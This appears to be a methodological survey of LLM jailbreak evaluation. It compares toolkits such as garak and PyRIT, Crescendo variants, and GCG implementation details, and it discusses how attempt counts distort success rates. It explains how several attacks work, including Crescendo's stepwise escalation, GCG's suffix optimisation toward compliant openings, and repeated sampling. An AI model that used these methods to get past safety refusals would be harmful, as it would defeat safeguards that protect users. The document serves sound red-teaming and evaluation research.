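Ordinary probes are hard to compare mainly because each one joins a technique to a goal and a detector. Suppose that a probe using encoded text to obtain slurs succeeds on 40% of attempts, and one using role-play to obtain software product keys succeeds on 10%. Encoding may be the stronger technique, slurs may be easier to obtain, or the slur detector may be more lenient. It is impossible to tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right. garak's *Writing a Probe* guide recommends naming probes after the technique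 and not the goal, such as "swap.Character" rather than "violence.Violence". This helps users find a probe, but the probe still combines a technique, a goal and a detector.

In 2026 garak's developers introduced a way to separate an attack's technique from the behaviour it tries to bring out, described in the *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* guide. The guide calls the behaviour an "intent" and gives it a code in a typology with four branches (Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety). For example, S005 stands for toxicity and S005hate for hate speech. Each intent comes with a short instruction. A new kind of probe, the IntentProbe, contains only a technique for turning such an instruction into prompts. In the first example, the model is asked to play a fond grandparent, and a tester can now apply this role-play to any intent in the chosen branch. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, the probe is now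 a transformation τ and the intents supply the requests P.

The garak report shows results as a matrix of techniques and intents. For a single intent, a tester can compare several techniques under the same detectors, much more cleanly than with ordinary probes. Comparing one technique across several intents is less clean, because garak chooses detectors by intent, so the detectors may change too.

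Context-aware scanning also includes a baseline, which the developers call "policy". It records whether the target shows a behaviour when asked directly, without any adversarial technique. If a model will write insults on request, a jailbreak that produces insults has added nothing. Two models with the same success rate under attack can therefore differ greatly in how much the attack contributed.

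As of July 2026, the developers described the feature as experimental and incomplete. They do not yet have tests for every behaviour in the typology, and ordinary probes still have a fixed intent. Sample size will also be a problem. The contributor guide suggests at least thirty prompts per probe, but with thirty independent prompts and a true rate near one half, the observed rate can easily be off by 18 percentage points. Dividing a probe's prompts among many intents makes each cell of the matrix even less precise.

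### PyRIT's objectives and techniques

*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that grew out of one-off scripts and that Microsoft's AI red team had by then used in over 100 operations. It has six components. Datasets hold requests and prompt templates. Converters change a prompt, for instance by translating it or turning it into speech, and a tester can stack several. Targets receive prompts, and scorers judge the responses. Attacks, which the 2024 paper calls orchestrators, combine the other parts into a procedure. Memory stores every exchange, including each prompt before and after conversion, so a reviewer can see what the tester wanted and what the target received.

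A PyRIT target can be the system under test, the helper model that writes attacks, the model that scores responses, or a storage account where the tester plants text for another model to read later. This makes the components very reusable. Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks, but also describes cases where they did not fit together. A language model needs a conversation's earlier messages, while a storage account has to supply an address for the next step of the attack. The developers also had to change the architecture when they realised that one target might take several prompts in a single request.

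A new target can require considerable work. In a demonstration, Lopez Munoz and colleagues used a standard PyRIT attack, with GPT-4o as the attacker, against Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten levels of increasing difficulty. They wrote the target connection and the scorers specially for the game. The attack obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. Gandalf kept no record of the conversation, so it handled each message of this "multi-turn" attack separately, although the attacker did keep a record.

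PyRIT separates the objective (what the tester wants to obtain) from the prompts. In the sealed-card example, the objective is to make the chatbot name the colour. Even if a converter disguises that request, or a helper model writes ten messages that never mention the card, the scorer can still judge the final response against the objective. A tester needs this separation to give a single-message attack and a long conversation the same task.

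In 2026 PyRIT extended the idea with a registry of attack techniques. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* guide defines a technique as an attack algorithm together with its settings, any helper model and its instructions, and any text that goes before the request. The dataset supplies the objective separately. The guide lists 11 techniques that use seven algorithms. Techniques that share an algorithm differ in their settings or in the text before the request.

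Ten of the 11 techniques need a helper model. Two testers can therefore choose the same technique from the registry but run attacks of very different strength if one has a more capable or more compliant helper. One of PyRIT's ready-made test campaigns, described in Microsoft's *Scenarios* guide, tests for this by keeping the target fixed and comparing success rates across helper models.

Another PyRIT campaign reproduces garak's encoding probe. It splits the single probe into two datasets of strings, 17 encodings and a scorer that checks whether the target decoded and repeated the string. By default, the campaign takes at most three strings from each dataset, so even a faithful translation between toolkits may not produce the same sample.

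### The TextAdaptive selector

Most PyRIT scenarios run every selected technique on every objective. TextAdaptive, described in Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* guide, instead learns which techniques work on the target and uses those more often. It follows an epsilon-greedy rule, which makes a random choice with probability epsilon (ε). By default, ε is 0.2 and the scenario tries at most three techniques per objective.

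1. For each new objective, the selector considers the techniques that are compatible with it.
2. If the run has not yet used some of these techniques, it tries one of them first.
3. Otherwise, with probability 0.2 it picks a technique at random. With probability 0.8 it picks the one with the highest success rate so far, meaning successes divided by attempts.
4. The scenario runs the technique, a scorer judges the response, and the selector updates that technique's success rate.
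5. After a success, the scenario goes on to the next objective. After a failure, it tries another technique, until it reaches the limit or has no compatible techniques left.

Suppose role-play has succeeded in three attempts out of six and tree search in one out of four. The selector will usually start the next objective with role-play. If that fails, it will probably try tree search.

The rule saves queries, but it gives early results a lot of influence. A technique that would succeed on 30% of objectives has a 70% chance of failing the first time. Its recorded success rate is then zero, and the selector tries it again only by random choice or after better-rated techniques have failed. With ten techniques and three attempts per objective, the selector needs at least four objectives to try each technique once, and the default datasets supply at most 28. Microsoft's catalogue also gives the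 "default" tag to only two techniques, role-play and many-shot (a long series of example exchanges placed before the request), so with default settings the selector chooses only between those two.

A sample run in the guide shows how the totals can mislead. The run had seven objectives, two compatible techniques and a scorer that counted anything other than a refusal as a success. The scenario succeeded on six of the seven objectives, or 86%, but the software printed an overall success rate of 46%. That figure pools 28 records: seven unmodified requests sent as a baseline, 14 individual attempts, and a summary for each of the seven objectives. Thirteen are marked as successes. To compare this result with a success rate from another toolkit, a tester has to recount the successes by objective.

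The success rates of individual techniques also need careful interpretation. Because the scenario stops at the first success, a technique tried second faces only the objectives on which another has just failed, and it may look weak because these are harder. On a different model, the selector may reverse the order, so that the technique previously tried second gets the easy objectives.

Despite its name, TextAdaptive is a generic search in the scheme of Nasr and colleagues. Some of the techniques it chooses from use the target's responses to rewrite their prompts, but the selector itself receives only whether each technique succeeded. It gets no information that a target refused because a filter matched one word, or that the target nearly complied. If every stored technique fails, all the success rates are zero and the selector has no better option to choose. A human attacker would then try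 to work out why the techniques failed and build a different one.

Promptfoo's *Architecture* guide describes a loop that goes somewhat further by using the context of earlier failures to write follow-up attacks. This can produce new prompts, but the procedure is still not designed for the particular target. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes human testers who sense that a model is about to refuse, drop the line of questioning and start a new conversation with a different approach. It also argues that passing a stored set of prompts can never show that a model is secure, although failing them does show a weakness.

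### One name, two tests: Crescendo

Crescendo is an example of how a method can change when it is added to a library. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced it as a conversation that begins with a harmless question related to the goal and escalates in small steps. Each message builds on the target's last reply, so the attacker never has to state the harmful request in full.

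The automated version uses GPT-4 to write the messages. After each response, one judge checks for a refusal. If the target has refused, the program deletes the failed message from the target's conversation, keeps it in the attacker's notes, and tries a different wording, up to ten times. If the target has not refused, two more judges assess progress towards the goal and pass their verdict to the attacker. Each conversation has at most ten rounds, and the program starts ten independent conversations per task.

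In a small experiment on Llama 2 70B, Russinovich and colleagues tested how the earlier messages in a conversation affected the model's last answer. They took a three-message exchange that led the model to use a swear word and measured the probability that its last answer would begin with "Sure" rather than a refusal. The probability was 99.9% with the whole exchange and 17.3% without the first message. It fell below 1% when the last message named the word instead of referring back to the model's own answer.

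Russinovich and colleagues note that a dataset of such conversations is hard to build because each message depends on the target's previous reply. They suggest that testers instead run the automated attack itself as a benchmark. Two models would then be tested with the same procedure but receive different messages.

Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* guide describes a PyRIT attack in which a helper model writes each message after reading the target's last response and backtracks after a refusal. The tester sets the maximum number of rounds and backtracks. An example in the guide allows two rounds and one backtrack, while the original study allowed ten of each, so it would be unwise to compare success rates from the two.

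The technique registry contains four more entries with "crescendo" in their names. One is "crescendo_simulated", and the others give the attacker a persona, such as a journalist conducting an interview. All four are tagged "single_turn" and use PyRIT's simplest algorithm, which sends a prompt and collects the response. The technique supplies the escalating conversation ready-made, and the target only has to continue it.

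The live attack tests whether a model can be led step by step to a harmful answer, while the simulated one tests whether it will continue a conversation in which the earlier steps have already happened. A model that reliably refuses at the third step could do well in the live test and badly in the simulated one, which skips that step. Another model might be more easily led by its own earlier replies than by replies that someone else wrote and attributed to it. It is hard to tell which attack is stronger without running both on the same models.

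Readers can't tell from the name Crescendo alone which version a tester ran. TextAdaptive offers only the four simulated variants, while a scenario that Microsoft built for its Foundry platform includes the live attack. AdversariaLLM's Crescendo uses the target's replies, and OpenRT classifies its own as multi-turn. OpenRT's comparison uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the helper model, while the original used GPT-4, so even two live versions can differ in the strength of the attacker.

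The number of turns also doesn't reliably indicate whether an attack is static. Some of PyRIT's multi-turn attacks are static because they send the same messages regardless of the responses. PyRIT's architecture description lists many-shot as a single-turn attack, but its technique registry lists it as multi-turn.

### Parts, techniques and harms

The categories so far are based on where a piece of code belongs in the software. Testers also classify attacks by technique and by the harm or risk involved, and reports sometimes mix the three kinds of category.

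garak labels its probes by technique, using categories from an interview study of dozens of people who attack language models. In NVIDIA's summary, the study has five families of strategy. Language strategies change the surface form of a request, for example by encoding it. Rhetorical strategies rely on argument or manipulation. The other three shift the context of the conversation ("possible worlds"), move it into fiction, or change how the attacker approaches the whole interaction ("stratagems"). The five families contain 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

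MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, covers a wider range of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from gathering information about a system to stealing data or causing damage. Jailbreaking a language model is one technique among many in ATLAS, whereas OpenRT divides it into 37 methods. Two teams that both report covering jailbreaking may therefore have done very different amounts of testing.

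HarmBench sorts its requests into harm categories by subject, such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that HarmBench also sorts them by form, into standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal requests. A contextual request comes with a realistic background story.

OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes a widely used list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The list includes both methods of attack, such as prompt injection, and results those methods can produce, such as disclosure of sensitive information. One test can fall under both headings, and garak lets a probe carry several labels. The example in garak's guide for contributors has the OWASP label for prompt injection and another for jailbreaks, although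 many researchers treat the two as separate attacks.

Derczynski and colleagues point out that grouping the same garak scan results by a different taxonomy changes the top-level scores and where the failures are concentrated. They advise testers to choose a taxonomy that fits the application.

### Does equal coverage mean equal difficulty?

Including one attack from each category to make a suite fair does not guarantee a consistent ranking of models. Zhou and colleagues ran 11 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same final judge, and sorted the attacks into three categories: human design, unusual encodings and languages, and automated prompt optimisation. Averaged over all 11 attacks, the success rates against GPT-4 and the small open model Llama 2 7B were nearly the same, but two suites with one attack from each category rank these models in opposite orders. The figures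 are average success rates in per cent.

| Attacks | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 33 | 31 |
| JailBroken, MultiLingual, GCG | 40 | 18 |
| ICA, CodeChameleon, AutoDAN | 25 | 44 |

These suites are hand-picked, but the problem extends beyond them. Taking one attack from each of the three categories gives 45 possible suites. Based on the published figures, GPT-4 looks more vulnerable in 30 of them and Llama 2 7B in 14, with one tie. Even when suites cover the same categories, the ranking depends on which attack represents each category.

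The models and most of the attacks date from 2023, but results on newer models show the same spread. OpenRT puts four methods, including Crescendo, in its contextual deception category, and their success rates against Mistral Large 3 ranged from 4.5% to 100%. The categories also differ between toolkits. EasyJailbreak classifies JailBroken and ICA as human design, while OpenRT puts both under linguistic and encoding attacks, so a suite balanced across one toolkit's categories may not be balanced across the other's.

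PyRIT's scenario for the Foundry platform groups its attack strategies as easy, moderate and difficult. These groups are the same for every target, but the difficulty of an attack depends on the model. Translating requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded on 63% of requests to GPT-4 and 2% of those to Llama 2 7B. Calibrating each attack on reference models first may not solve this, because results can differ widely even within a model family. An attack that hides requests in ciphers succeeded on 28% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 76% of those to the larger Vicuna 13B.

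## One attack run from different codebases

Crescendo's versions differ because library developers changed its design. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a stricter check on whether evaluations that use the same named attack measure the same thing, because its inventors published the algorithm, the code and the default settings. HarmBench, EasyJailbreak and AdversariaLLM all include GCG.

### How GCG works

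Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG to find a suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. The attacker needs white-box access and chooses a target phrase with which a compliant model might begin its answer, normally "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. At each step, the program measures the loss

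L = −log p(target phrase | request + suffix)

which falls as the model becomes more likely to open with that phrase. The gradient of the loss gives a shortlist of promising changes to the suffix. The program tries 512 of them, keeps the best and repeats, for 500 steps by default. It never searches for a harmful answer directly. It relies on the tendency of a model that has begun by agreeing to carry on.

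Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, range from 2% to 91%. Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they computed a separate suffix for each request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced the rival attack PAIR, reported 2%. Nguyen and colleagues ran half the default number of steps and got 34%, 18% or 4%, depending on the judge. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2026), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues got 91% from one version of their code and 63% from another.

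These studies also used different requests, judges and rules for counting attempts, so the range does not show how much the code matters. Beyer and colleagues tested the effect of the code by changing its details while keeping the algorithm the same.

### Six versions of the same test

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the first 100 requests from HarmBench. They tried the current suffix on the model after every step and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Their reference version used Meta's recommended chat template, a strict token filter, a system message and a 16-bit number format.

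| Change from the reference version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 0.85 |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used implementation | 0.78 |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 0.73 |
| Model weights stored as 8-bit integers | 0.71 |
| No system message | 0.47 |

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The chat template adds markers to separate the system message, the user's message and the model's reply. Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, supplies a default template for Llama 3.1 that differs from the one Meta recommends. Some templates also insert the current date, as *AdversariaLLM* points out, so the same script can send a model different input on different days.

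The token filter determines which tokens the search may put in the suffix. The version that scored 0.73 was not limited to ASCII, which covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, so it could also use accented letters and other scripts. Storing the model's weights as 8-bit integers saves memory by rounding them more coarsely.

The template, system message and number format are part of the target, so a tester who takes them from an attack's code may change the target without meaning to. Beyer and colleagues note that papers often don't state these details clearly, so two results labelled "GCG on Llama 3.1" can come from differently configured models.

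The system message made the largest difference, and leaving it out made Llama 3.1 appear far more robust. The right setting also depends on the model. Beyer and colleagues followed Meta's recommendations by including a system message for Llama 3.1 and omitting it for Llama 2. A library that uses the same setting for both models will test one of them against Meta's recommendation.

The smaller gaps are less certain. With 100 requests, chance could easily account for the difference between 0.77 and 0.85. All versions were tested on the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison might detect smaller effects, but the published totals are not detailed enough for one. The 14-point range among the five versions with a system message is harder to attribute to chance, although comparing only the highest and lowest of five results exaggerates the difference.

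Beyer and colleagues also describe the 8-bit model's success rate as 14% lower, but they are comparing it with the Hugging Face version, which has a different template too. It is six points lower than the reference version's rate. The paper is inconsistent about which filter was used for the 0.85 result. Its table lists the strict filter, but its text mentions the filter from the official GCG code.

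### Whitespace and impossible inputs

The gap between 63% and 91% on Llama 2 came from a single whitespace token. Llama 2 begins every response with this token, but the standard software does not add it to the target phrase. If a programmer forgets to insert it, GCG optimizes for "Sure" at a point where the model is very likely to produce whitespace, and much of the search goes into overcoming that tendency.

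GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 HarmBench requests within 250 steps with the token in place, and on 63% without it. The faulty version raises no error, and the software strips the whitespace when it converts the response to text, so a tester who reads the responses will see nothing wrong. Beyer and colleagues advise developers to compare the target phrase with the model's actual output token by token.

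Another kind of error lets an attack use inputs that no user could type. GCG edits tokens directly, but a chatbot user can only send text, which a program called a tokenizer divides into tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has separate tokens for "sea", "son" and "season". GCG can place "sea" next to "son", but when a user types "season", the tokenizer always produces the single token. An attack that depends on the two-token version works only if the tokens are fed directly to the model.

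Most implementations try to filter out invalid token sequences by converting the suffix to text and back and checking that the tokens stay the same. *AdversariaLLM* reports that this misses cases where the end of the request merges with the start of the suffix, or the end of the suffix with the template. Its own filter converts the whole conversation at once. In a test on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this filter found additional invalid sequences in 94% of runs.

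The problem was smaller than that percentage suggests. The new filter rejected 56.4% of candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%, a difference of about four candidates in a typical run of 250. In some cases, the new filter removed up to 15% more. In the experiment on Llama 3.1, replacing the strict filter with nanoGCG's changed the outcome by only one request in 100. The whitespace error seems to matter much more, at least for Llama 2.

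*AdversariaLLM* also reports that its corrections to tokenization, including the whitespace fix, led to "up to 28% higher ASR". This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, though the paper doesn't specify. Its example is GCG on Llama 2 7B, for which Beyer and colleagues describe the gap between 63% and 91% as 28%, although the relative increase is 44%. Beyer is the lead author of both papers. *AdversariaLLM* also describes the difference between the two filters as 2%, which is closer to the gap in percentage points (1.7) than to the relative increase (3.1%).

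Running prompts in batches can also change a model's responses. Testers usually do this to save time. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, each prompt should get the same response in a batch as it would alone. With the standard software, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses matched over 256 tokens. AdversariaLLM's replacement raised this to 71%.

The error varied greatly between models. For R2D2, which HarmBench's developers had trained to resist GCG, responses in a batch matched the correct ones for less than one token on average with the standard code and about 110 tokens with the replacement. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the replacement shortened the match from 55 tokens to 46. *AdversariaLLM* gives no figures for how often these differences turned a refusal into a harmful answer, so their effect on success rates is unknown. Still, a comparison between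 R2D2 and another model would be hard to trust if it relied on the standard code.

### The same target phrase for every model

Even flawless code can compare models unfairly. Nearly all the target phrases supplied with HarmBench begin with "Sure, here", and some models rarely begin an answer that way. Against those models, GCG has to change the style of the answer as well as overcome the refusal, so they look more robust than they are.

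Beyer and colleagues checked this with a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. They measured each model's loss on the standard opening phrase, which is higher when the model is less likely to begin its answer that way. The losses varied widely, so the phrase did not suit all models equally. Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, although there was nothing to refuse. Beyer and colleagues suggest that these models' training data contained similar phrases as examples of what to avoid.

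Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found that replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target phrase raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3, which usually begins its answers with "Here". They then developed a method that chooses a target phrase for each model and request. The table gives success rates in per cent for 50 requests, averaged over four runs. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete and realistic.

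| Model | Success, fixed phrase | Success, chosen phrase | Refusals, fixed phrase | Refusals, chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 24.0 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 54.6 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 45.0 | 48.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 |

All four models look about equally robust with the fixed phrase, but with phrases chosen for each model, Llama 2 is clearly the most robust and Llama 3 is more than twice as vulnerable.

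Style accounts for only part of this change. Zhu and colleagues also selected phrases that tended to lead to full answers, which matters because a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and then write something useless. Gemma 2 often did this. It refused outright only 4% of the time with the fixed phrase, so GCG could easily get it to appear to agree, and the improvement came from better answers after the opening. Refusals by Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 fell by about half or more, which fits the explanation that the fixed phrase had been hard to produce. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select phrases and to score the final responses, which could favour their method, but they found similar relative improvements with three other judges.

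A defence can exploit the fixed phrase without making a model much safer. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 resists several attacks that use the standard phrases but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. A suite of mostly GCG-like attacks would therefore overstate its robustness. Choosing a phrase for each model removes this bias, but the models then face different attacks, and the comparison depends on whether the tester chose every phrase with equal care.

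### What an attack costs

AdversariaLLM measures the resources an attack uses by recording the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of floating-point operations. A query here means a forward pass, a single run of an input through the model. Unlike the number of operations, elapsed time depends on the hardware.

Attacks also divide their budgets differently between search and sampling, which AdversariaLLM records separately. GCG uses most of its budget to search for a prompt, which it can then send once. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and collects many responses, uses most of its budget on sampling. This difference affects how easily an attack can be detected. An attacker can run GCG's search unnoticed on a private copy of an open model, but the operator of a commercial chatbot may notice and block someone who sends thousands of similar requests.

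The choice of unit can greatly change how two attacks compare. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes per request, plus 500 backward passes to compute gradients. PAIR needs at most 60 responses from the target and 60 from its helper model. If each GCG pass and each PAIR response counts as one query, GCG needs more than 2,000 times as many queries. But a 500-token response takes 500 forward passes, so at that length PAIR needs up to 60,000 passes, excluding judging, and GCG needs only about four times as many. Even this comparison is approximate, because a pass through a large model takes more compute than a pass through a small one.

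Counting only final responses has the opposite effect. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG produced one response per request and PAIR up to nine, so GCG appears to need less computation. But GCG had run for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates in total, before producing that response.

Beyer and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of attacks must fix either the budget or the success rate. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of requests using 1,000 units of computation, and another on 75% using 10,000. The second may be the better attack, or it may only have run for longer. A tester can give both 1,000 units and compare their success rates, or measure how much computation each needs to reach 60%. If neither quantity is fixed, the comparison is informative only when one attack succeeds more often with less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues fixed the success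 rate and measured the computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

In published comparisons, researchers usually run GCG with its default settings and then describe it as needing a lot of compute, although it can reach high success rates in far fewer steps. Reporting the success rate at every step, as AdversariaLLM does, lets readers compare attacks at whatever compute budget they choose.

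The same rule applies when a tester runs one attack on several models, but equal budgets may not produce equally strong attacks. Both versions of GCG ran for 250 steps on Llama 2, and the one with the whitespace error wasted many of them. If a library contains that error, Llama 2 gets a weaker attack than models that do not start with a whitespace token. Preparation should also count as part of the search, even though testers can reuse the results. To choose target phrases, for example, Zhu and colleagues generated candidates with four uncensored models and sampled 25 completions for each candidate.

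### Shared code and shared bugs

In AdversariaLLM, Beyer and colleagues argue that shared, tested code would prevent most of these errors. A programmer could fix the whitespace problem once for everyone, and a stored record of the exact tokens would let others check a result. They add that inconsistent set-ups waste computing power, because each team has to rerun earlier attacks under its own conditions before it can compare results.

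Attacks rebuilt from a paper alone can perform worse than attacks rebuilt with the original code. Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Access to the code added 48.6 percentage points for one complicated attack and 5.3 for a simple template. The five attacks are not a random sample, because Fang and colleagues chose some of them for their large gains, and none is a white-box attack like GCG.

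*HarmBench* warns that a comparison isn't necessarily fair even if everyone runs the original published code. It found that changing only the length of the target model's responses changed success rates by up to 30% when success was judged by matching refusal phrases. A shared library can keep such settings the same for all attacks and models.

Many researchers still write their own code, and Beyer and colleagues give sensible reasons why. Existing libraries can be inflexible and unreliable. Some are designed to hide the differences between models behind a common interface, which makes them hard to learn and can conceal problems a tester needs to see. Nobody guarantees that a library will still work in a few years, and universities give little credit for maintaining one.

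New attacks may also need code that a library cannot supply in advance. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) standardise the requests, the scoring and the code for defences, but deliberately leave out standard attack code because they expect a good attacker to change the attack for each defence. Contributors instead submit the prompts they found and the responses they received, so others can check the results without using the same attack software.

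Shared code also spreads mistakes to everyone who uses it. Beyer and colleagues found that the GCG implementations in both nanoGCG and HarmBench often failed to remove special tokens and impossible inputs. If every laboratory used a library with the whitespace error, they would all overestimate Llama 2's robustness, and their similar results would show only that they had run the same code. Separate implementations are inconvenient, but a gap like the one between 63% and 91% gives researchers a reason to look for the cause.

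Testers are also more likely to look for mistakes that lower an attack's score than for mistakes that raise it. The system built by Fang and colleagues automatically ran another round of repairs on any attack that scored more than ten points below its published success rate, and kept the repaired version only if it scored at least as high as before. Attacks that scored too high received no such check. One exceeded its published rate by 20 points, partly because the new version retried more effectively, and this stronger version kept the original attack's name.

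## Counting attempts: Generation Exploitation against GCG

Huang, Gupta and colleagues invented an attack called Generation Exploitation and compared it with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the study for allowing one attack 392 responses per request and the other only one.

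### One response against 392

Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how the model picks each token, without changing the wording of the request. These settings include temperature; top-k, which restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens; and top-p, which restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Higher values make the responses more varied. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses with each of 49 configurations, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate classifier judged whether it was a success.

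GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the request, ran for 500 steps under one fixed setting. The target model then generated a single response using the final suffix, and only that response was judged.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote out what each figure estimates. Let φ₀ be the fixed setting, Φ the set of 49 settings, τ₅₀₀ the transformation that adds GCG's final suffix, and L(P; φ)ₖ the kth response to request P under setting φ. With P drawn from 𝒟 in both cases,

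α_GCG = Pr[ J(L(τ₅₀₀(P); φ₀); P) = 1 ]

α_GE = Pr[ max J(L(P; φ)ₖ; P) = 1 ], with the maximum over all φ in Φ and k = 1, …, 8

The maximum equals 1 if at least one of the 392 responses passes the judge, so Generation Exploitation's figure is an any-of-K rate with K = 392, while GCG's is a one-attempt rate. The second formula slightly simplifies the procedure by having the judge both choose and score the response. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried both versions, using the separate scoring model lowered the success rate only modestly.

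They suggest that a fairer comparison would test 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produces as it runs and count a request as a success if any of them works. Beyer and colleagues counted GCG's successes similarly, so their 77% on Llama 3.1 and the 31% here are also different quantities.

### The repeated-attempt formula

Suppose that a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore

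Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁹², or about 0.02, so at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives success rates of 9.6% with ten attempts and 39.5% with 50.

A tester can reasonably assume that attempts are independent when sampling fresh responses to the same prompt, but not when running a search that uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. If independent attempts use different settings, each has its own probability of success, and the chance that all K fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K).

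Promptfoo also suggests using the formula in reverse to estimate the success rate per attempt from a published any-of-K rate. For Generation Exploitation, 89% in 392 attempts gives about 0.6% per attempt. But Chouldechova and colleagues measured a one-attempt rate of about 20% on the same model. The estimate is far too low mainly because the reverse calculation treats every request as equally difficult.

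### How the average hides the spread

Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and 49 settings as the original study, but sampled 49 responses per request under each setting, for a total of 240,100 responses from each of two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, whereas the original study had stopped at 1.0. The repeated sampling let them calculate both a one-attempt rate and an any-of-49 rate for each setting.

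On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Most settings therefore did little to make an average response more harmful, which partly contradicts the original claim that some settings leave models more vulnerable. This pattern is weaker on the smaller model, where the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

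The any-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays flat because a higher temperature spreads successes across more requests. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so a request succeeds almost always or almost never. At a higher temperature, many requests that used to succeed reliably succeed less often, and many that had practically no chance gain a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

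A made-up example with 100 requests shows how large the effect can be:

| Chance of success per attempt | One-attempt rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests at 100%, 80 at 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 requests at 80%, 80 at 5% | 20% | 94% |

The two rows could describe one model at two temperatures or two models at the same temperature. A tester who compared two such models on one attempt would call them equally safe, but on 49 attempts one would look almost five times as vulnerable as the other.

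*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical model by treating each request's chance of success as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *a* and *b*. When *K* is large, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *K*^(−*a*). If many requests have a tiny chance of success, *a* is small and the any-of-*K* rate rises slowly.

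Attacks with different spreads can therefore change rank as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. One randomly changes letters and capitalisation, and the other, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write suffixes. ADV-LLM succeeded on more requests with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

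Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, though in a less controlled comparison. DeepInception, a template that nests the request inside layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses per request and the rephrasing attack only one such search, DeepInception rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. Some of that fall may be due to having one starting point instead of five, rather than to having fewer responses.

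### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone raises the success rate, a jailbreak needs to do better than plain requests sent the same number of times. Published studies don't always check whether it does. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. It allowed each method about 50 attempts per request, but sent each unmodified request only once as a baseline.

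Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the best jailbreak method reached 88% on that model, most of the others stayed below 60%, and the one-attempt baseline was 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different judges, but expect the judges to agree on most responses. The target model is also somewhat uncertain, because their main text names the 7B model for this run while the appendix mentions only the 13B model.

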